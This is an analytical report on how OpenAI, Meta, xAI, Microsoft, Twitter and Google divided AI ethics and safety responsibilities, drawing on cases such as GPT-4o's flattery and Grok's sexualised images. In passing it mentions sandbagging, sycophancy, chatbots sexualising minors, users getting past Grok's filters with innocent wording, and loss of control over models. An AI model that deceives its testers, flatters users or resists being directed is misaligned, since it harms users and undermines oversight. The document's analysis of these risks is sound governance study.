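Nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed a related risk, persuasion, from its frontier safety framework. The first version, a beta from December 2023, had covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Persuasion meant the risk that a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI graded each risk from "low" to "critical" and said it would release a model only if every grade was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium", so a more persuasive successor could have exceeded the limit.

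On paper, persuasion risk had an owner, because OpenAI had committed to look for it, measure it and hold back a model that scored too high, with its leadership making the final decision.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It also lists "research categories" that the company would study although they did not yet meet these criteria. These include "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, but persuasion is neither a research category nor a tracked one.

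OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in three other ways, each dealing with a different source of harm. The Model Spec covers a model that manipulates a user of its own accord. Restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying apply to customers such as campaign consultants. Misuse investigators look for deceptive operations that are already running.

None of the three obviously replaces the measurement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target that the company trains towards and evaluates models against. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The Spec is a useful standard of conduct, but it contains no persuasion score that would delay a launch.

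Investigators working after release are a weaker substitute for testing before release than they may seem. Suppose an old model's messages change the minds of 3% of readers, and a new model's messages change 6%. A propagandist could then get the same effect with half as many messages. Investigators who find such operations partly by noticing accounts that post in bulk would have less to notice. A test before release would at least have warned them that the new model was more persuasive.

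There is a reasonable case for the change. Persuasion is hard to grade because results depend on the topic and the reader, and its effects usually build slowly. The remedies may lie in election law and media regulation more than in a developer's lab. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue, or cover it under its existing rules on model development and use. He added that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

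Critics disliked losing the commitment. One blogger wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version, because similar frameworks at other laboratories lacked it. If the other frameworks did lack it, the change removed the main example of a company promising to test for persuasion risks before launch and act on the result.

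The evidence is a change in OpenAI's published rules and isn't tied to a particular harm. OpenAI may run persuasion tests that it doesn't publish. The old persuasion category would probably have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, because persuasion tests measure whether people change their minds and a sycophantic model mostly confirms what users already believe.

Of the four cases, persuasion is where the boundary between mandates matters most. It ranges from mass manipulation, which could be a severe harm, to a sales chatbot wearing down a confused customer, which is an ordinary question of consent. When OpenAI limited its safety framework to sudden or irreversible harms, it moved both kinds of persuasion to its rules on behaviour and use, without the fixed test before launch. By August 2026 OpenAI was saying that AI ethics had no single owner, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who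 is responsible for the remaining risks.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's case differs because ethics staff were part of the process. In August 2025 Reuters reviewed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to accept when building and training chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards let chatbots engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They also let Meta's AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

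According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* repeats the detail about the chief ethicist, but its source is also Reuters. The claim therefore has only one source, though a strong one, because Reuters read the document and Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

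Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that it had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages Reuters raised, and declined to provide the updated document.

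The standards ruled out describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had considered the risk to children, but drew the line in an indefensible place. Meta could also change the rules, and did so within weeks of the questions. There is less evidence on measurement. Stone's remark about inconsistent enforcement implies that Meta's chatbots sometimes broke its policies, and The Wall Street Journal had already reported that they flirted with teenagers, but Meta gave no figures.

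Meta's explanation raises a different problem. If company policy banned these conversations while the chatbot standards permitted them, a contractor training a chatbot would naturally follow the standards, which had worked examples. Several offices had signed the standards, but someone also needed to compare them with the policy.

More signatures don't necessarily make a document safer. If the legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist had each reviewed the passage independently, and each had a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, all four would miss it only once in 625 cases. The passage got through, which suggests that the reviews weren't independent. Each office may have checked only its own part, or trusted the others, as Ting's work on redundancy would predict. They may also have shared an assumption about what was acceptable. No public record shows which of these happened,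 or what any office said during the review.

Approving a 200-page document is also a weak form of ownership, because an approver answers for the whole text but may never have seen a test of how the chatbots treat a 13-year-old. It would have been better for the office responsible for children's safety to sign off on the pages about children, after seeing the results of test conversations in which staff posed as minors.

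Separate mandates do not explain this case, because the function that merging ethics and safety would add was already involved, and its approval did not prevent the error. After the report, Meta changed its chatbots to avoid discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The Grok case has been investigated in the most detail. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began posting photographs of real women and children and asking Grok to undress them. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

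Two companies were involved. X Corp. runs the social network, and xAI develops Grok. They became sister companies under one holding company in March 2025, and SpaceX, also Musk's, became the parent of that company in February 2026. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, describes three ways to use Grok and what the companies had assessed before the scandal:

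| Way to use Grok | Operator | Who can see the images | Privacy assessment before the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside X ("Grok on X") | X Corp. | People with a link | Covered an older image model, but not the one in use |
| @Grok account, which replies to posts on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread | No separate assessment |
| Grok app and website | xAI | People with a link | Part of xAI's general assessment of Grok |

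Most of the trouble involved @Grok. xAI told the commissioner that @Grok needed no assessment of its own because it only offered another route to existing services. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok, unlike the other two services, published its images to everyone in the thread. The pattern resembles Leplat's steelworks example, discussed by Leveson, in which accidents clustered at the boundary between two departments. Here the boundary was between xAI, which ran the account, and X Corp., which ran the platform where the images appeared.

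xAI had recognised in its assessment that someone could use an AI model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It relied on its safeguards, and on limits on how many requests people could make without logging in. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) a "low" risk. In December the company made image editing easier by adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users then got round the filters with innocent-looking words.

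X's reports to European regulators have a similar gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X also interpreted "protection of minors" narrowly, as mostly a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. Children who appear in other people's photographs can be harmed without having an account, so a team that followed this interpretation would not have been looking for harm to them.

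Neither company could reliably say how much harm had occurred. xAI told the commissioner that it had no dependable way to count such images from the Grok app and website. X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. It later said its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations, but did not give the original number.

X Corp. said it began its crisis procedure on 28 December. xAI was able to block these requests to @Grok but did not do so until 8 January, and the block did not reach the other two services until 14 January. News organisations estimated that 1.8 million sexualised images were produced between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 160,000 a day. The commissioner called the response insufficient and untimely.

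X Corp. and xAI say that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, rejected this because the companies had built the image tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In June 2026, he found that both had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies disagreed, said they took all reasonable steps against such material, and described new filters and checks. They agreed to outside audits and regular monitoring but refused to suspend the tool. Dufresne said "I can't force them to do it", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

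Other regulators have yet to reach a decision. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, and it was still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In the UK, Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content and has not found a breach, according to its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom's mandate also has a gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that form of generation.

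Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, alleging that executives chose sexual content to win users for a lagging product, whereas the Canadian account is one of poor assessment. Virginia says in its suit that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A spokesperson for SpaceX and X did not immediately respond to the outlet. If the states prove their claims, better mandates would have changed little, because the executives would have known the risk and accepted it. That would support the view that authority matters more than structure.

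The known facts about xAI's staffing fit either account. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI, claiming that it fired him in September 2025 before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim says he reported directly to Musk, so by his account he did not lack access to xAI's leadership. His warnings included discrimination and information about weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). One employee was therefore raising both a typical ethics concern and a typical safety concern. Kim's claims are allegations in a lawsuit, and they concern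 different harms from the images.

### Sorting the causes

Most of the cases have more than one cause. In the table, "no mandate" means that nobody had the job of looking for the risk, and "no test" means that nobody measured it before launch. "No power to stop" means that the people who saw the problem could not block the product. "Owned but misjudged" means that the people responsible considered the risk and got it wrong. The entry for Grok follows the Canadian findings and would change if the US states prove a deliberate choice.

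| Case | No mandate | No test | No power to stop | Owned but misjudged | Did separating ethics from safety cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | No | Main cause | Testers could only advise | Managers trusted user ratings over testers | Partly |
| Persuasion at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI divided the work three ways | Main gap: no published test before launch | No persuasion score can hold back a model | Unknown | Yes, though no harm is on record |
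| Meta's chatbot standards | No | Unknown | No | Main cause | No |
| Images made with Grok | Partly: @Grok had no assessment of its own | No reliable count of images from the app and website | No, the companies could act | Main cause: xAI rated the risk "low" | No |

Separating ethics from safety fully explains one of the four cases, the persuasion gap, and partly explains the flattery in GPT-4o. It doesn't explain Meta's standards, which the company's chief ethicist had approved, or the Grok images, where the division that mattered was between two companies with the same owner.

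## Whether the work survives the closing of an ethics team

The teams and rules in the four cases existed at the time, but companies also close ethics teams. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter all closed or broke up such teams between September 2022 and November 2023. Managers who close a team usually say its work will continue elsewhere. Outsiders can partly check this by listing the team's tasks and looking for who now does each one.

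### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and moved most of the others to different jobs. It closed the team on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and principles for AI.

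Former staff said the team had linked those principles to the products. Colleagues would read the principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how, and wrote rules "in areas where there were none". It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers imagine how a product might harm people while they could still change it.

For example, in 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text using an OpenAI model. Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. A designer can't work out what to do about that from a principle like fairness. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for their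 name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in its first countries without adopting either proposal. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since the company could have addressed the concerns in other ways. But the team still existed when it wrote the memo, so its closure can't explain why Microsoft didn't adopt the two proposals. The team could give advice but couldn't make the company follow it, which Ali and colleagues found was true of most ethics staff.

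John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team in a meeting about the October cut that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He also said the team was "evolving" towards focusing more on individual product teams, which is the usual argument for embedding. Platformer had a recording of the meeting, so the account of his remarks doesn't depend on the memories of laid-off staff. Microsoft also said it had spent six years increasing the number of people in product teams and the central office who were accountable for its principles, so Fortune (2023) described the roles Microsoft cut as "arguably redundant".

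### Complaints about Copilot Designer

A year after the closure, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones described poor communication between the central office and one product team. On his own initiative, Jones had been testing Copilot Designer, another Microsoft image generator built on an OpenAI model, and found that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) wrote that he had reported several problems to the Office of Responsible AI. Emails to the office went to five employees. He got no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not forward them reports about their products.

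If that leader was right, one unit knew about the fault, another could fix it, and the two didn't communicate. Jones also ran into the boundary between developer and deployer. When he first found a way round the model's safeguards, Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself. But he told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful images because OpenAI had added different safeguards to its own product. Microsoft could therefore have fixed much of the problem itself.

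Microsoft said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones and appreciated his testing. After he went public, its filters appeared to become much stricter, according to an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Nobody has described how such reports moved through the company before Ethics and Society closed, so the episode doesn't show that the closure caused the problem. But the missing step resembles the team's old job of taking concerns from the central office and applying them to particular products.

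### Microsoft's reviews in 2026

The Office of Responsible AI is now at the centre of a much larger system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also records more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", meaning those that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. That is almost a quarter of all the sensitive-use cases Microsoft has handled since 2019.

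A product team at Microsoft starts by answering a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. The team then assesses its own product, and central staff add their own tests for riskier products. A specialist red team attacked the company's systems in more than 100 operations in 2025. The Office of Responsible AI advises on sensitive uses. Responsible AI champions inside the product groups help colleagues apply the rules, so others have taken over the work of turning principles into design decisions.

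A council of vice presidents sits above them all, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In 2022, Montgomery had cited demands for speed from Scott and one other executive. Scott can hold back a product, which Ethics and Society never could, but he also has a reason to want it launched.

Two of the newer policies cover risks that other companies have left without a clear owner. One of them, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, applies to AI systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them. It requires teams to use techniques that stop the system behaving like a person and to set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The policy also covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI left out of its release tests for GPT-4o.

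The other policy is Microsoft's frontier safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control to it, meaning a model's ability to stop people from reliably directing, changing or shutting it down. Microsoft also added harmful manipulation, ten months after OpenAI dropped the related risk of persuasion from its own framework.

Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for the two additions, loss of control and manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for them. For chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, it describes what counts as low, medium, high and critical risk, and promises to release a model only once safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium. Microsoft has thus said it will look for loss of control and manipulation without yet setting a limit that a model could exceed.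 In its change log, the company presents the additions as an update after new rules in the EU, New York and California, and in its transparency report it says that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

The review totals measure activity rather than harm prevented. Microsoft would have published the same total whether reviewers had changed 50 of the 2,500 products or 1,000. Outsiders would learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which is Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of real authority.

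Microsoft does describe a few changes made after testing. Testers of its image model MAI-Image-1 noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children when the prompt hadn't asked for them, so the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. These examples show that tests can change a product, though Microsoft chose which ones to publish.

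Microsoft lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for MAI-Image-1 and its successor, MAI-Image-2. Copying an artist's style, one of the old ethics team's concerns, isn't on the list, even though MAI-Image-2 now runs in Bing Image Creator, the tool that the 2022 memo was about. Microsoft's lawyers or another group may be dealing with it, but the public record doesn't show who, if anyone, has taken it over.

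Microsoft has made it easier to report problems since Jones's complaint, and has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. Its security response centre, which investigates reported faults, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of its cases as harm caused by AI, which would be about 80 if the percentage refers to those 600. This figure comes closer to measuring harm than a count of reviews does, but it could rise because of more harm or better reporting. It also leaves out harm to people who never complain, such as an artist who doesn't know that strangers are copying their style.

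### Meta's two ethics teams

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to help product teams find and address possible harms to society. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reports that it had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts, who consulted outside privacy specialists, academics and users. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff that teams would shrink. Meta said it would move most members to other jobs, though it did not promise everyone a place. It also said it remained committed to the team's aims, but it did not name a new owner for them.

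In November 2023 Meta broke up a second team, Responsible AI, which had worked on problems such as bias in the company's models. Most of its members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. The move embedded staff near the people who built Meta's chatbots, but nothing public shows whether any of them had a say in the chatbot standards that Reuters later exposed.

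### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta still had reviewers who judged whether a new feature might invade privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content, and product teams could not launch without their approval. Privacy reviews have been compulsory since Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2025 the company began to automate the process. It planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

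Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. An AI system usually responds immediately with the risks it identified and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself checks that it has met them, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

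Meta's main reasons for automating reviews were speed and consistency. It does tens of thousands of reviews a year, and its experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Michel Protti, who runs the programme, said automation would "simplify decision-making". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that such systems could cut duplicated effort if people check them. In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation. Protti told staff "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

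Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Both had worked in or near the functions Meta was shrinking, so they had a stake in the argument, but Krieger's point about incentives also follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

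The dispute is over what counts as low risk. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed it considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) describes how Meta divided the work that October. AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit its decisions later, while people would still review anything with high or novel risk. But the sorting depends heavily on the questionnaire, and the people who answer it want to launch. Even an honest engineer will leave out a risk they don't know about, such as that a feature could expose teenagers to strangers.

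Audits can measure this problem better than they can prevent it. Suppose Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them, and that 1% of the automated approvals, or 180, miss a serious risk. If auditors check a random 5% of the approvals without error, they will look at 900 and find about nine of the faulty ones. The other 171 products will stay on the market. However, Meta could estimate from the audit that about 1% of its automated approvals miss a serious risk, and compare that with the rate for human reviewers.

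By March 2026 Meta had turned its privacy review into a single Risk Review programme covering privacy, safety and security. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, says that in most cases AI now makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. He wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". He also says outcomes are "dramatically better", but he doesn't report how many risks the system catches or misses, or how often a review changes a product.

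Meta has published such figures for a different kind of review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that screens changes to Meta's software and automatically approves the safer ones. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, which were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused serious faults a fiftieth as often. The comparison makes the system look better because it selects low-risk changes. If those changes were already 50 times less likely to cause a serious fault, the fault figure would be the same even if the automated review added nothing. Still, engineers can count reversals and faults, whereas an error log won't show that a product makes some teenagers miserable.

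The newest complaints from inside Meta concern a separate process, the moderation of users' posts. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already doing half of that work in June 2026. In November several employees told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that the AI handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) gives the company's reply that newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people in its own tests. Both claims could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people overall while doing worse in some languages, just as the pharmacy's phone system met its target while failing callers with one accent.

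Also in November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, Meta's AI agent. The investigation followed reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Privacy reviews are meant to catch such faults. Investigators may find out whether a person or an AI system reviewed Muse before launch, but no public evidence yet connects the reported faults to the automated reviews.

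### Twitter's published audits

In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team as part of a cut of about half its staff. The team, led by data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, was unusual because it published evidence of problems with Twitter's own products.

In 2021 Twitter's ethics team tested the software that cropped photographs in users' timelines and found that it favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. That summer the team offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms in the same software, and the winner showed that it favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. For this one risk, the company had staff who looked for the problem and measured it, and managers who changed the product.

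Members of the team worked on a larger study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, which tested whether the company's ranking of posts helped some politicians more than others. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of users on a chronological timeline. The researchers compared the share of that group who saw a politician's posts with the share among users with the ranked timeline. If 20 in every 1,000 people see a post on the chronological timeline and 30 in every 1,000 see it on the ranked one, the ranking has amplified it by 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers did not know why, and finding the cause was the obvious next job.

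The dismissals ended this series of published audits, and Twitter named nobody to continue it. In March 2023 the company became more open in one respect by publishing part of the code that ranks posts, but nobody can tell from that code which politicians the ranking favours without the trained model and the users' data. Outsiders also found it harder to collect their own data, because Twitter was by then charging at least $42,000 a month for access, which Platformer noted was more than most researchers could afford.

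One of the team's methods, public testing, survived outside the company. In August 2023 Chowdhury helped to run a public event at DEF CON, the hacker conference that had hosted the cropping contest, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it that way, but only the company can run a randomised comparison on its own users, so that part of the work could not continue elsewhere. The platform, now called X, later failed to assess Grok in its reports to European regulators, but no one has shown that the old team would have been responsible for that assessment.

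### Comparing the work before and after

The tasks fared differently depending on who else could do them:

| Task of the closed team | Who took it over | Part of ownership in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: turning principles into design rules | Champions in product groups, with written requirements | Stopping: no published count of changed or delayed products |
| Microsoft: protecting artists from imitation | Nobody named in public | Looking |
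| Meta: finding possible harms to society in new products | Product teams, with AI making the first pass and experts checking | Measuring: no published rate of missed risks |
| Meta: testing models for bias | Former team members in product and infrastructure groups | Answering: no named head |
| Twitter: publishing tests of its own algorithms | Nobody named in public | Looking and measuring |

Tasks that help a product to launch, such as working out which rules apply to it, were the easiest to reassign. The tasks that disappeared from public view mainly protected outsiders, such as artists, or gave critics evidence. Five tasks at three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the table includes only tasks that somebody described in public. Staff may have continued some of this work without announcing it.

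Judging whether people came to more harm after the closures is harder still, because no comparable company kept its team while everything else stayed the same. The closures coincided with mass layoffs and, at Microsoft and Meta, with a rush to release generative AI. Closing a team can also change what a company knows about harm. Suppose a company launches 40 products, eight of them have a harmful fault, and its ethics team finds all eight. It then closes the team and launches 200 products, of which 40 have a harmful fault, but people now notice only half of those:

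| | Products | Harmful faults | Faults anyone notices | Apparent fault rate | True fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the team | 40 | 8 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| After the closure | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% | 20% |

A critic could correctly cite the records to say that known faults have risen from eight to 20, and the company could correctly reply that its recorded fault rate has halved. Products are exactly as likely to be faulty as before, but because of the closure, 20 faults now go unnoticed.

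A better comparison needs a test that doesn't depend on the closed team. Microsoft could run the same tests on the product groups that received people from Ethics and Society in 2022 and on those that didn't, then compare the results, though managers may have sent those people to the riskiest products. Outsiders can more simply try the prompts Jones used, or the artists' names that raised concern in the 2022 memo, on each new version of a company's image tool and count the harmful results.

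## Whether safety staff should sit with model builders

Google and OpenAI have moved their ethics and safety staff more often than they have dismissed them, and most arguments about these moves are about access and independence. Staff who work beside the people training a model hear about changes early and can test unfinished versions, but they may report to the person who most wants the model finished. Staff in another division may report to someone with no launch date to meet, but they may not see a new model until it is almost ready.

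Google and OpenAI have each tried placing safety staff with model builders and keeping them separate. Google moved responsibility staff into its main AI laboratory in 2024, then moved about 90 people out of it in September 2026. OpenAI set up and closed several specialised safety teams before July 2026, when it put its safety staff under an executive who also leads research.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the disputed paper

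Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team and led it for about two years with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist best known for showing that facial recognition works better on white people than on Black people. The team was part of Google Brain, a research division that also built AI models, so its members could easily talk to the people whose work they studied.

In November 2020 a senior manager, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract a paper she had written with Mitchell and other Google researchers, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). Gebru and her co-authors had argued that AI systems that imitate human language could hurt marginalised groups. Google used such technology in some of its search results. Executives would also have accepted removing the Google authors' names, according to *Google's A.I. ethics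 team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). Gebru questioned the order and left in early December. She says Google fired her by email, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Gebru and Mitchell considered their manager, Samy Bengio, an ally, but his manager, Kacholia, dealt with Gebru directly. A sympathetic boss can't make a team independent if someone higher up can overrule that boss, and here the people higher up worked for the company whose technology the paper criticised.

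Google also had a more routine way to control what its researchers published. In 2020 it introduced an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics", such as the oil industry and content recommendation systems, to keep them from causing legal or regulatory trouble, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Companies have good reason to read papers before publication, since an author may reveal a trade secret by mistake. But a reviewer looking for legal trouble will tend to object most to papers that document harm. Mitchell said publicly that the policy could lead to censorship.

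Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she had used automated software to search emails for examples of Google discriminating against Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. When Google suspended her network access in January, her union said it was concerned about retaliation. Her dismissal is weaker evidence about independence than the order to retract the paper, because Google gave a reason unrelated to her research. Much of the wider dispute was also about how Google treated its Black employees.

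The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put the Ethical AI team and its other fairness teams under Marian Croak, an engineer who had been working on the reliability of Google's services. Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, but Croak reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, so the team still belonged to the part of the company that developed the technology. After thousands of workers protested, Google changed the team's manager and promised to improve how the company reviewed research papers, but didn't give the team a reporting line outside research. Bengio, whose responsibilities Google had cut, resigned in April.

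The disputed paper was research for publication, and neither Gebru nor Mitchell was trying to delay a launch. Blocking the paper would have weakened a different safeguard, outsiders' ability to learn what Google's own researchers had found. Twitter's ethics team provided that safeguard by publishing audits until the company dismissed the team. A team can have excellent access to a company's engineers and still be unable to tell outsiders what it learned.

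### Google's move towards the models

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, which Google had formed by combining Google Brain with DeepMind. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would move "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the company's central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing.

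The same reorganisation strengthened the argument for sitting with the model builders, because Google was concentrating its work on large models in Google DeepMind, which would supply the other divisions. If ten products use a model that gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, someone who finds the fault during training has to persuade one team to fix it. After launch, they may have to persuade ten teams, and each may add a different filter.

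Some harms appear only in a particular product, though. A model's general dieting advice may be harmless in a search result but dangerous in an app that remembers a teenager's weight and sends daily encouragement. Google's two groups of responsibility staff could each assume the other was checking the app. Pichai said the company was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, which would help if they covered how a product uses the model.

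Pichai wanted the reorganisation to simplify decisions and speed up work. Safety staff could now warn engineers earlier, but they worked for a laboratory whose leaders had to deliver better models quickly. The memo gave safety staff no veto or separate budget. It promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" but did not name who would decide if the responsibility staff and the engineers disagreed.

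### The move to global affairs

Google reorganised Google DeepMind again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had run the laboratory, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and now reports to Pichai. He oversees the Gemini models, research on the most advanced AI and the Gemini app, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

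Later that month, Google told about 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team that they would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the move after reading an internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). Google planned the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

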